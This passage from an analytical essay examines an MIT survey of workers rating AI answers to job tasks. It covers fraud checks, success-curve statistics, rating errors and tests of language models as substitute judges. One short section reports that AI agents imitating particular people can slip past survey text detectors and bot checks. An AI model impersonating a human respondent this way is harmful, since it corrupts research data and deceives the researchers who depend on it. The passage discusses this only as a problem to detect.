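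A fraudster needs to do more than pass a check. In a letter, ResearchDMR replied that Westwood did not show that an agent could join a panel such as Prolific and stay on it. The agent would need a believable account history and would have to avoid the platform's checks on devices and unusual patterns of answers. The evidence so far supports this reply. Xu and Malkin found no participants using agents that control a web browser. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how people and language models read legal texts, cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents.

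Agents keep improving, though, and the MIT team collected data until July 2026. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily spot careless AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a particular person throughout a survey. Such agents still leave behavioural traces, and combining several of these worked better than any existing detector. The MIT team's checks on time and engagement use such traces, but Mertens and colleagues don't say whether they tested the checks against an agent.

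Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes identity checks, more than 110 screening checks and a refund of twice the cost of any submission that its bot checks flag. Researchers have to switch the bot checks on, and Mertens and colleagues do not report whether they did. The refund does not cover AI agents that the bot checks miss.

### False claims of experience

People who lie about themselves may be a more common problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found a worldwide trade in survey-taking, in which groups share tips on getting into surveys and people buy and sell Mechanical Turk accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. Prolific's identity checks should stop some of this, but an American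 who passes them can still falsely claim to have been a paralegal.

Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves polls that people sign up for online, but that no one method does it reliably. The MIT survey at least combines several methods.

Mertens and colleagues could also directly verify the work history of some participants in some occupations. They found no meaningful differences between these participants' responses and those of participants who had only passed the other checks. This is the best evidence that false claims about work history did not distort the results. It would be stronger if they had reported how many people they verified and in which occupations. Similar averages also don't rule out a problem, because an impostor who judges by general impressions might accept about 60% of answers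 too, but not the same ones a real worker would accept.

A modest number of raters who falsely claimed to have done the job would have little effect on the overall share of answers accepted. If 10% of raters were impostors who accepted 80% of answers, an overall share of 60% would mean that genuine workers accepted about 58%. The effect could be larger in an occupation with few raters. If three of ten raters were impostors who accepted answers at that same 80% rate, an overall share of 60% would mean that the seven genuine workers accepted only about 51%.

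## How the acceptance cut-off and rating errors change the MIT results

Mertens and colleagues collected the MIT ratings mainly to find out how AI progress spreads across work. They contrast two patterns. In a "crashing wave", AI fails at nearly all tasks above a certain length until a better model suddenly succeeds at many of them. In a "rising tide", each new model does somewhat better on short and long tasks alike. They conclude that progress looks like a rising tide, which would give workers and governments several years to prepare. This conclusion depends on how steeply the acceptance share falls as tasks get longer, and raters' mistakes could make the fall look gentler than it is.

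### The curve at three cut-offs

Mertens and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a + b × log10(T)

- p is the probability that a worker's score reaches the cut-off.
- T is the number of minutes a person would need for the task, as the worker estimates it.
- x is the log-odds of success, ln[p / (1 − p)]. It is 0 when p is 50% and 2.2 when p is 90%.
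- a is the log-odds for a one-minute task, since log10(1) = 0.
- b is the success-duration slope, the change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long. A rising tide has a slope near zero, and a crashing wave has a large negative one.

The median task in the survey takes 165 minutes. At a cut-off of 7, the published values are a = 1.02 and b = −0.27. Since log10(165) is about 2.22, x = 1.02 − 0.27 × 2.22 ≈ 0.42, which gives p ≈ 60%. For a task ten times longer, x falls by 0.27 to 0.15, and p is about 54%. The table shows the same calculation for the stricter cut-offs.

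| Cut-off | a | b | Acceptance share, all ratings | 165-minute task | 1,650-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 1.02 | −0.27 | 60.0% | 60% | 54% |
| 8 (average quality) | 0.57 | −0.26 | 49.7% | 50% | 43% |
| 9 (superior quality) | −0.52 | −0.21 | 27.0% | 27% | 23% |

The choice of cut-off affects the headline figure much more than the length of the tasks does. Raising the cut-off from 7 to 9 lowers the figure by 33 percentage points, while replacing a task of under three hours with one of more than three working days lowers it by only four to seven.

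A looser cut-off would move the figure just as far in the other direction. The 10th percentile of the scores is 4, which means "useful with edits", so about 90% of the answers were at least that good. Mertens and colleagues chose 7 because they study automation, where nobody corrects the AI's work. A firm whose staff will edit every draft anyway could reasonably use 4, and one that competes on quality might require 9.

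The shape of the curve hardly depends on the cut-off, so even if the rising tide is an artefact, choosing 7 did not cause it. The slope is shallow at all three cut-offs. At each one, large models beat small ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, and newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length.

### The trend and the projections for 2030

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues add a term for the date when each model came out:

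x = a + d × R + b × log10(T)

R is the release date in years since the start of 2023, and d is the yearly gain in log-odds. The fit uses 31,596 ratings of frontier models, the best available in each period. At a cut-off of 7, it gives a = 0.438, d = 0.411 and b = −0.308. For the 165-minute task, the formula then gives a success rate of 57% for a model released in April 2024, 80% for one released at the end of 2026 and 93% for one released at the start of 2030.

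Two measures summarise the pace of improvement. The failure-halving time is how long the share of unacceptable answers takes to halve, for tasks of between five minutes and 24 hours. The doubling time is how long newer models take to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long.

| Cut-off | Failure-halving time | Doubling time | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88–97% |
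| 8 | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85–96% |
| 9 | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78–91% |

Mertens and colleagues write that progress is "even faster" at the stricter cut-offs. This is true when progress is measured by doubling times, but it is slower when measured by halving times.

The halving times lengthen largely because of the shape of the logistic curve. The failure rate shrinks each year by a proportion of roughly d × p, where d is the yearly gain in log-odds and p is the success rate. A group of tasks with a 27% success rate therefore takes more than twice as long to halve its failures as a group at 60% with the same yearly gain. That gain differs little between cut-offs. Across the whole survey, the log-odds of success are about 0.36 higher for 2025 models than for older ones at cut-offs of 7 and 8, and 0.41 higher at a cut-off of 9.

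The same property makes the projections for 2030 look closer together than today's results. Between April 2024 and January 2030, a yearly gain of 0.411 adds about 2.4 to the log-odds. This would raise a success rate of 60% to 94% and one of 27% to 80%, shrinking the gap from 33 points to 14. But the failure rates would be 6% and 20%, so an employer who has to redo the failures would have about three times as many to redo in the second case. In the published projections, models fail on 3–12% of tasks at a cut-off of 7 and on 9–22% at a cut-off of 9.

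The projections extend a trend from about 18 months of model releases by more than four years. The error bands in the published chart cover only the statistical uncertainty in d, not the possibility that the trend changes. Mertens and colleagues call the projections an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow, but this holds only if progress doesn't speed up. An alternative formula, the complementary log-log curve, gives similar numbers, which is some reassurance about the choice of curve but not about whether the trend will continue.

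Researchers could test the forecast before 2030. The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, and the formula already predicts how workers would rate answers from models released since then.

### Why a flat curve gives a short doubling time

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a research or software task can be before a model's chance of success drops to 50%. They found that this length doubled every four to seven months. It is misleading to compare that doubling time with the MIT figure of 2.7 months and conclude that AI is improving even faster at ordinary office work.

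To derive the doubling time, hold the success rate fixed, which also fixes the log-odds. A model released t years later gains d × t. A task twice as long loses |b| × log10(2), or about 0.301 × |b|. The two cancel when

t = 0.301 × |b| / d

With the MIT values, t = 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411 ≈ 0.226 years, or 2.7 months.

The slope is in the numerator, so a flatter curve shortens the doubling time even if models improve no faster on any task. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve from METR's data and got a slope of −1.08. With that slope and the MIT survey's yearly gain, the doubling time would be 9.5 months.

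The formula can also convert doubling times into yearly gains. With a slope of −1.08, doubling times of four to seven months imply a yearly gain of about 0.56 to 0.98 in log-odds, more than the 0.41 in the MIT survey. The estimate is rough because the slope pools many models, but it suggests that AI has been improving faster on METR's tasks, even though the MIT doubling time is shorter.

In the extreme case, the doubling time is almost useless as a measure of progress. If the slope and the yearly gain were both a tenth of their estimated size, the doubling time would still be 2.7 months, but the success rate on a typical task would rise by about one percentage point a year instead of ten. Mertens and colleagues make the same point with a diagram, and for this reason they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which they put at 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

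A flat curve also makes the feasible task length unstable. In the first version of the paper, Mertens and colleagues report that frontier models in the second quarter of 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours. Raising the cut-off from 7 to 8 reduced this to nine minutes, and at a cut-off of 9 no task length reached 50%. In the same version, they report a length of about a day for the following quarter. An eightfold increase in three months is hard to reconcile with their estimated doubling time of 3.8 months. The two figures probably come from different ways of fitting the data. On a curve this flat, a difference of less than nine percentage points in the success rate is enough to change the estimate from three hours to a day.

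### Errors in the task lengths

T is each worker's guess at how long a task takes, and random errors in it flatten the curve. Some tasks recorded as long are really short, and some recorded as short are really long, so the two groups differ less than truly long and short tasks do.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether random errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the difference between their slope and METR's. They assumed the true slope was −1.08, added random errors to the estimates and refitted the curve, 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was 5.5-fold. With errors that large, which they call implausible, half of all one-hour tasks would have estimates above five and a half hours or below eleven minutes.

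However, the test treats the workers' estimates as exact before adding errors to them. If the estimates already contain errors, the true task lengths must be less spread out than the estimates, and smaller errors can flatten the slope by the same amount. The following rough calculation is not in the paper. The middle 80% of the estimates run from 30 minutes to 25 hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.66 in log10(T). To flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27, errors would have to make up about three quarters of the variance in the estimates. This corresponds to a median error of only about 2.4-fold, which is plausible for someone estimating how long a report takes.

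It would also mean that the true lengths of the middle 80% of tasks differ by at most a factor of about seven, say from one hour to seven. That is hard to believe, because the survey includes both restaurant bills and nine-month training programmes. Mertens and colleagues are therefore probably right that errors in task length can't account for the whole difference, but the errors could matter more than their test suggests. If the median error were twofold, the true slope would be about −0.5 instead of −0.27, and the doubling time would be about five months.

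The slope is nearly the same whether workers estimated the time before reading the AI's answers (−0.262) or afterwards (−0.270).

### Answer order and attention checks

The survey showed the five answers in a fixed order until early February 2026 and shuffled them after that. The slope is −0.361 in the 12,640 ratings with a fixed order and −0.243 in the 48,205 with a random order. Given the standard errors, chance is unlikely to explain this gap.

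Mertens and colleagues say that the flatter slope under random order, if anything, strengthens their conclusion. This is fair, since random order is the better design. However, the fixed-order and random-order ratings come from different periods and may also differ in their mix of occupations and tasks. For the median task, the success rate is nearly the same, at 59% with a fixed order and 61% with a random one. The order of the answers therefore affects claims about task length but hardly changes the headline success rate of 60%.

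The results by attention check are more puzzling, because workers who failed one of the four checks have almost the same slope as workers who failed none (−0.272 and −0.267). If careless rating flattened the curve, the first group's curve should be flatter. The yearly gain does differ between the groups. In Mertens and colleagues' tables, which calculate it using all the models and not only the frontier ones, it is 0.414 among workers who passed every check and 0.336 among those who failed one. The less attentive workers apparently saw less of the difference between old and new models, as one would expect if more of their verdicts were wrong.

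One possible reason the slope didn't also change is that each worker supplied both the time estimate and the scores. A worker who finds a task easy may guess a short time and also mark generously, which would link length to success even if workers didn't read the answers closely. Workers couldn't affect the release dates in this way, because the survey chose which models they saw. If this explanation is right, the yearly gain is the better test of how carefully people rated, and careless ratings make progress look slower than it was.

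### Wrong verdicts

Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can cancel out in an overall average, but they don't cancel out in a curve.

Call the share of bad answers that workers accept e0 and the share of good answers that they reject e1. If a fraction p of the answers is truly good, workers accept p × (1 − e1) good answers and (1 − p) × e0 bad ones. Adding these gives

observed p = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1) × p

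Any difference in the true success rate is therefore multiplied by 1 − e0 − e1 in the measured rate. This result comes from *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998), which applied it to survey answers about whether people had changed jobs.

The table shows an illustrative calculation with invented error rates. It assumes that the true slope is METR's −1.08 and that workers accept 20% of bad answers and reject 10% of good ones, so measured differences shrink to 70% of their true size.

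| Task length | Truly good enough | Accepted by workers |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 minutes | 80% | 76% |
| 165 minutes | 57% | 60% |
| 1,650 minutes | 31% | 42% |

The acceptance share for the median task is 60%, the same as in the survey and only three points too high. But the share falls by 34 points from the shortest task to the longest, instead of 49, and the slope is about −0.74 instead of −1.08. A study can therefore get the median task's share nearly right and still understate how much harder long tasks are.

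Constant error rates would have to be very high to produce the MIT slope alone. Workers would need to accept about 40% of bad answers and reject more than 30% of good ones, which is close to rating at random. Lower rates would flatten the slope considerably if combined with errors in task length. With the error rates in the table and twofold errors in the time estimates, a true slope of −1.08 would be measured as about −0.4.

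The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes equally often on short and long tasks. Meyer and Mittag (2014) warn in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* that the simple formula fails when the error rate depends on the variable under study. The error rate probably does depend on task length here, since a wrong total on a restaurant bill is easier to find than a mistake in a hotel rota with dozens of shifts. Suppose workers accept 10% of bad answers to the shortest task in the table but 35% of those to the longest, and still reject 10% of good ones. The acceptance shares become 74% and 52%, and the slope is only about −0.47. If workers were instead more likely to reject good answers to long tasks, the curve would look steeper than it is.

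Wrong verdicts shrink the yearly gain and the slope by about the same proportion, so the doubling time, which depends on their ratio, barely changes. They also limit the acceptance share. If workers reject 10% of good answers, the share can't exceed 90% however good the models become. The upper ends of the projections for 2030, 97% at a cut-off of 7 and 91% at a cut-off of 9, are therefore possible only if workers rarely reject good answers.

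Hausman and colleagues also showed how to estimate the error rates and the true curve together from the same data. The method works best when the data include cases where success is almost certain or almost impossible, because the error rates can be read directly from the acceptance share in those cases. The MIT survey has few of them. For frontier models in 2024, the fitted success rate ranges only from 67% for a six-minute task to 44% for a five-day one.

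The correction can also increase bias. Meyer and Mittag tested such corrections on survey answers about food stamps, which they could check against official records. When the errors were related to people's characteristics, corrections that assumed no such relationship increased the bias in every case they examined. Corrections that used good information about the errors worked well. The MIT survey has no second ratings, which could have supplied some of that information.

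### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues considered several other reasons why METR's slope is four times theirs. METR's tasks include some that take a person only seconds, and models almost never fail on these. Leaving out the shortest tasks only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling strong and weak models could flatten a curve, but with few exceptions, single-model curves in the MIT survey are not much steeper than the pooled one. Adjusting for differences between workers and models leaves the MIT slope at about −0.25, and comparing tasks only within the same occupation flattens it further, to −0.17.

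Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, while most of the MIT tasks are open-ended, with many acceptable answers.

They also offer a simple theory of how the kind of task could affect the slope. Suppose a task requires a chain of steps, and one fatal mistake anywhere in the chain ruins the result. If the number of steps grows in proportion to T^γ, and σ measures how much the number of steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake varies from one attempt to the next, then

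b = −γ / σ

The curve is steep when longer tasks have much longer chains of dependent steps. One early mistake may stop a program from working. In a training plan, a weak paragraph about the budget need not spoil the section on mentoring, so a longer plan may have more parts without having a longer chain.

This is plausible, but the subject of the work can't be the main reason. Computer and mathematical jobs are the closest to METR's subject, and their slope in the MIT survey is −0.29, hardly different from the overall figure. The format is a likelier reason, since even a week-long task gets an answer of at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that this limit would hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper. It could equally make the curve flatter, because a good outline of a week's work is much easier to produce than the work itself.

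If so, the survey shows that AI writes short answers about long tasks nearly as well as it does about short tasks. That would be weak evidence against a crashing wave in jobs where AI has to carry out the whole task.

### How the estimates moved with more data

The first version of the paper, dated March 2026 and released in April, used 17,205 ratings. The July version has 60,845.

| | First version | July version |
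|---|---|---|
| Acceptance share at a cut-off of 7 | 60% | 60% |
| Slopes at cut-offs of 7, 8 and 9 | −0.31, −0.30, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.26, −0.21 |
| Slope for frontier models | −0.387 | −0.308 |
| Yearly gain for frontier models | 0.369 | 0.411 |
| Failure-halving time | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

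The acceptance share stayed the same, and the halving times fell by about 10% to 15%. The doubling time fell by almost 30%, to just below the first version's 90% confidence interval of 2.9 to 4.6 months. Most of that fall comes from the flatter slope, since the new slope with the old yearly gain would give a doubling time of 3.0 months. The main change was therefore in the estimated effect of task length, and someone who looked only at the doubling time would overestimate how much faster AI progress was than the MIT team first thought.

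The projections changed less between versions than they appear to, because the target year also changed. For a 165-minute task at the start of 2029, the first version's formula gives 88% and the July version's gives 90%.

The overall slope flattened from −0.31 in the first version to −0.27 in July, partly because the survey switched from a fixed answer order to a random one. The slope is steeper for fixed-order ratings, which fell from about 75% of the data to 21%. Within each group, though, the slope became slightly steeper, going from −0.340 to −0.361 with a fixed order and from −0.223 to −0.243 with a random one. The team also discarded 43.0% of responses in the July version, up from 34.6%, so the later results don't simply add new ratings to the old ones.

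The slopes for individual job families changed most. In the first version, personal care and service had a slope of −0.93, based on 485 ratings. That was close to METR's slope, and Mertens and colleagues singled out the job family as an exception to the rising tide. With 1,770 ratings, its slope is −0.39, still the steepest of any job family but far from a crashing wave. The slope for arts, design and media jobs flattened from −0.41 to −0.18. More data also made it easier to distinguish small effects from none, and the share of job families with a statistically significant negative slope rose from about a quarter to about half.

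## Language models in place of the workers as judges

More data changed several of the MIT estimates, but every extra rating costs money and takes a worker's time. A language model could rate the same answers for much less. Lyu and Thompson tested whether LLM judges would have given the same results as the workers. They built a test set, O*NET-BENCH, from 45,796 of the survey's ratings and used it to compare 33 judge configurations with the workers.

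A configuration is a model together with a prompt and settings. Twenty of the 33 use one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, in different ways. The rest use Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Llama 3.3 70B, or combine several judges. The results therefore cover fewer than 33 models.

Lyu and Thompson used 36,649 ratings for training, 4,646 for validation and 4,501 for the final test. No worker or task appears in more than one set, so a judge trained on the training set can't do well on the test by memorizing a particular worker's habits.

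### Order, level and averages

Suppose a worker with paralegal experience scores five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a language-model judge scores the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them in the same order as the worker, but at a cut-off of 7, the worker accepts three of the five and the judge accepts none.

This example from Lyu and Thompson separates two kinds of agreement. **Agreement on order** means the judge prefers the same answers as the worker. **Agreement on level** means the judge gives similar scores, with a similar spread, and so accepts a similar share of answers. Lyu and Thompson also measure **agreement on averages**, which means tasks or occupations with high average scores from workers also get high average scores from the judge.

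They measure agreement on order with pair accuracy. For each assignment, they take every pair of answers that the worker scored differently and calculate

pair accuracy = (pairs in the worker's order + ½ × pairs that the judge scores equally) / all such pairs

Guessing gives 50%, and so does giving every answer the same score.

A judge can have a pair accuracy of 100% and still rank the averages of two sets in the wrong order. If the worker scores a second set of summaries from 3 to 7 and the judge scores them from 5 to 9, again in the same order, the worker's average is higher for the first set (7 against 5), but the judge's is higher for the second (7 against 3). Across the judges, Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 cases in real answers where a judge ordered the answers to each of two assignments perfectly but disagreed with the workers about which assignment had the better answers.

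### Ordering answers by their words

All 33 configurations order pairs better than chance. The median pair accuracy is 63.1%, and the best is 65.8% among the 32 configurations that scored nearly every answer. The best judge is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Lyu and Thompson trained further on the workers' ratings.

The word-count program that picked workers' preferred answers 64.3% of the time beats more than half of the judges and nearly matches the best one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program learned from all 36,649 training ratings, while most judges were given a few examples or none. Still, it shows that a pair accuracy in the low sixties is weak evidence that a judge has checked whether an answer is right. A simpler program that uses only an answer's length and its position in the survey gets 59.2%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's 59.5%.

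Ties explain part of the poor results. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly every answer an 8, so it scored one answer above the other in only 5.1% of the pairs. It ordered 63.1% of those pairs correctly, but its pair accuracy over all pairs is 50.7%.

The 65.8% figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often two workers would rank the same answers in the same order. The best judge would be nearly as good as a second worker if two workers agreed on only 70% of pairs, but far worse if they agreed on 90%.

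### From 3% to 98% acceptance

The judges differ much more in the overall level of their scores. Workers accepted 61.1% of the test answers, while individual judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9% of them. The table shows some of the configurations. Mean bias is the judge's average score minus the workers'.

| Judge | How it sees the answers | Pair accuracy | Mean bias | Acceptance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
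| Claude Opus 4.7 | One at a time | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Together | 61.9% | −2.09 | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | One at a time | 55.8% | −1.09 | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with further training | Together | 65.8% | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with further training | One at a time | 59.6% | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One at a time | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One at a time | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |
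| Word-count program | One at a time | 64.3% | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Workers | Together | – | 0 | 61.1% |

Most of the judges are stricter than the workers. Twenty-nine of the 33 have a negative bias, and the median bias is −1.18 points. Claude Opus gave a lower score than the worker on 86% of the answers. The judges also rarely use the top of the scale. Lyu and Thompson ran GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku on all 45,796 answers, and each gave a 9 to fewer than one answer in 2,000, while workers gave a 9 to more than one in four.

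Further training on the workers' ratings made Qwen score answers too high when it rated them one at a time, and it never gave a 7. Lyu and Thompson had the model output its single most likely score for each answer. Workers gave a 9 more often than any other score, so this method may have led the model to choose from the top of the scale nearly every time.

Pair accuracy is a poor guide to the average score a model gives. Claude Opus and the generous version of Qwen have almost the same pair accuracy, but their average scores are 4.4 points apart.

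### The right average with the wrong acceptance share

GPT-OSS has the smallest bias of any language model in the test, only 0.12 points. It still accepts 78.4% of the answers because its scores are less spread out than the workers' and cluster near the cut-off.

In an invented example, a worker scores five answers 3, 5, 9, 9 and 9, and a judge scores them 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. Both averages are 7. With a cut-off of 7, the worker accepts three answers and the judge accepts four, because the judge raised one bad answer from 5 to 7. The judge also scored the three excellent answers lower than the worker did, but they still pass, so their lower scores don't affect the share of answers accepted.

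Bunching can also make the acceptance share too low. The word-count program has a bias of only −0.05 but accepts 43.5% of answers, because many of its predictions fall slightly below 7. In the extreme case, a program that gives every answer the training average of 6.92 has almost no bias and accepts none of them.

Lyu and Thompson tested each of these measures as a way to choose a judge. They randomly split the test tasks in half 1,000 times, each time picking the best judge on one half and checking its acceptance share on the other.

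| Judge chosen for | Average error in acceptance share | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pair accuracy | 10.5 points | 65.7% |
| Smallest mean bias | 17.3 points | 54.6% |
| Most accurate acceptance share | 5.8 points | 63.9% |

Choosing the judge by its error on the figure that the researcher wants to report nearly halves that error and lowers pair accuracy by less than two points. An error of 5.8 points is still large compared with a year of AI progress, which the MIT survey estimates at 7.9 to 10 points.

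### How a better order can make averages worse

Lyu and Thompson asked for scores in two main ways. In one, the judge sees a single answer and fills in the survey's long questionnaire. In the other, it first sees an example assignment with scores from a worker, then sees all the answers to a new assignment together and gives each one only the overall score.

For the further-trained version of Qwen, switching from single answers to sets raised pair accuracy from 59.6% to 65.8%. But the correlation between the judge's averages and the workers' fell from 0.215 to 0.096 for tasks and from 0.254 to 0.087 for occupations.

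The likely explanation is that a judge shown a whole set scores each answer mostly by its place in that set. The prompt encourages this with the instruction to "rate each relative to the others". Suppose workers score three good answers to one assignment 7, 8 and 9, and three bad answers to another 2, 3 and 4. A judge that scores by place might give both sets 5, 6 and 7. It would rank every pair within each set correctly, but its averages would no longer show that the first set is better. Consistent with this, only 18.1% of the variation in the judge's scores was between assignments when it saw whole sets, compared with 37.8% when it saw single answers.

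This is one of the study's firmest results, because Lyu and Thompson registered their predictions in advance and then confirmed them on the validation ratings. But it is narrow, because when they tried the same switch on six models, ordering improved in all six, while averages clearly got worse only in two versions of Qwen that differ by one round of training. Both versions had been trained to rate single answers, so the whole-set prompt differed from what they were trained on. The switch also changed the examples and the questionnaire, not just the grouping, so it isn't certain which change made the averages worse.

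A partial fix is to collect both kinds of score, then reassign the single-answer scores within each assignment to match the judge's ranking when it saw the whole set. Each assignment's average score stays the same, but the method requires running the judge twice. For the version of Qwen with two rounds of training, this recovered 27% of the improvement in ordering, measured by the correlation with workers' scores.

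The correlations for occupations are low partly because the workers' averages are unreliable, with a reliability of only about 0.093. Under the usual assumptions about random error, even a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with them at only about √0.093 ≈ 0.30. The correlation of 0.254 for single answers could therefore be close to the best possible, although the reliability figure is uncertain.

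A researcher might instead use a judge to decide whether AI does acceptable work in an occupation. Workers accepted most of the sampled answers in 211 of 307 occupations, while Claude Opus did so in one. GPT-OSS is closer to the workers, and its verdict differs from theirs in 30.9% of occupations. But a program that calls every occupation acceptable differs in 31.3%, so GPT-OSS provides almost no information about which occupations the workers would call acceptable.

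### Calibrating the scores

If a judge is too strict, a researcher can adjust its scores. This adjustment, called **calibration**, uses answers that both the judge and the workers have rated to estimate which worker score usually goes with each judge score. Lyu and Thompson used isotonic regression, a form of calibration that requires only that a higher judge score never give a lower predicted worker score.

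Calibration removes almost all of the bias, leaving at most 0.003 points in each of the 32 near-complete configurations. But calibrated scores are still poor predictors of how a worker will rate a particular answer. Even the best judge's calibrated scores explain only 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Their typical error is 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for predicting the average every time.

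Calibrating the average also doesn't correct the acceptance share. The calibrated scores bunch near the average of about 7, so applying the cut-off to them still leaves a median error of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability that a worker will accept each answer, and then averaging those probabilities, reduces the error to at most 0.1 points.

However, a researcher can estimate the total just as well without a judge, by assuming that workers would accept the same share of the unrated answers as they did of the rated ones. A small error in the total after calibration is therefore no evidence that the judge has contributed anything. To contribute, the judge has to predict which answers workers will accept, and these judges do that poorly.

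Calibration had a similar limit in a study of essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores were up to 219 points apart. Using 100 essays with human scores to correct each model's average reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which can't be corrected by shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount.

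*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that using a calibrated judge to compare AI models is riskier than using it to score one model, because a correction that works for one model's answers may not work for another's. If an AI judge were used to extend the MIT survey to new models, and it scored their style more generously than workers do, a correction based on older models would overstate progress. The answering model accounts for 34.6% of the variation in the best-ordering judge's scores but only 5.8% of the variation in the workers' scores. Some of that gap is harmless, since random variation between workers lowers their percentage.

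### Combining a judge with a few human ratings

A researcher who can afford some human ratings doesn't have to choose between the judge and the workers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described a way to combine them that gives valid margins of error even if the judge is bad. The judge rates every answer, workers rate a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is:

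estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (worker − judge) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 40% of all 4,501 test answers, and that on a sample of 500 of them, workers accept 61% and the judge accepts 41%. The estimated share of all the answers that workers would accept is then 40 + (61 − 41) = 60%.

Whether this beats using the 500 human ratings alone depends on how well the judge predicts them. With the best weighting, it can reduce the margin of error by at most

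1 − √(1 − R²) = 1 − √(1 − 0.085) ≈ 4.3%

where R² is the share of the variation in workers' ratings that the judge explains. In Lyu and Thompson's simulations, the results ranged from about 4% better than human ratings alone to 2% worse. When they also used the sampled ratings to calibrate the judge, the margins of error came out 2% to 12% wider than with no judge at all.

The gain is easier to picture as a number of extra ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

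effective ratings = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

where n is the number of human ratings, N is the number of answers and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge and the humans. With 500 human ratings of 4,501 answers and a ρ² of 0.085, the combination is worth about 541 human ratings. With a ρ² of 0.4, it would be worth 776. Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth the trouble from about 0.4, and that below 0.2 a researcher should use the human ratings alone. The judges in the MIT test fall well below both thresholds.

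The workers' own inconsistency is probably one reason for the low figure. Collecting several ratings for each answer would average out some of that inconsistency and could make the judges look more useful, but it would also use up the human effort that the method is supposed to save.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Researchers who test the newest models will often have to use such a judge, because no stronger model is available.

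The method can still be very useful where the judge is good. In an example with simulated data, Arawjo compares two versions of a tool that writes feedback for job seekers. One version writes more plainly and is truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gives long answers higher scores and rates the two versions the same. Fifteen human ratings of each version are enough to correct the estimate to 1.43 points.

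In that example the judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, high enough that a researcher could easily have checked no further. Arawjo found that high agreement doesn't prevent false findings. In one simulation with yes-or-no scores, a biased judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, yet about 37% of statistical tests on its raw scores showed a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. A consistent judge has little random error, so even a slight preference for one group of answers can look statistically significant.

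### Juries and new versions

Another popular remedy is to combine scores from several judges, or from one judge asked several times. Lyu and Thompson tried both, and the combined scores were still about 1.2 to 1.5 points below the workers' scores. Averaging can't remove strictness that is common to all the scores.

A panel of model judges adds little accuracy if its members make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked a small Qwen model to choose the better of two answers and took a majority vote over repeated attempts. One vote was right 46.3% of the time, three votes 47.5% and five votes 48.2%. The errors of repeated votes from their Qwen judges correlated at 0.94 or more on that test, so a second vote added almost no new information. Mixing models from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors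 were independent.

A judge's consistency is a poor guide to its quality for the same reason. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three sets of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated their verdicts, but both clearly favoured answers in a particular position. Stronger models tend to show less of this bias, but Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of their better judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers.

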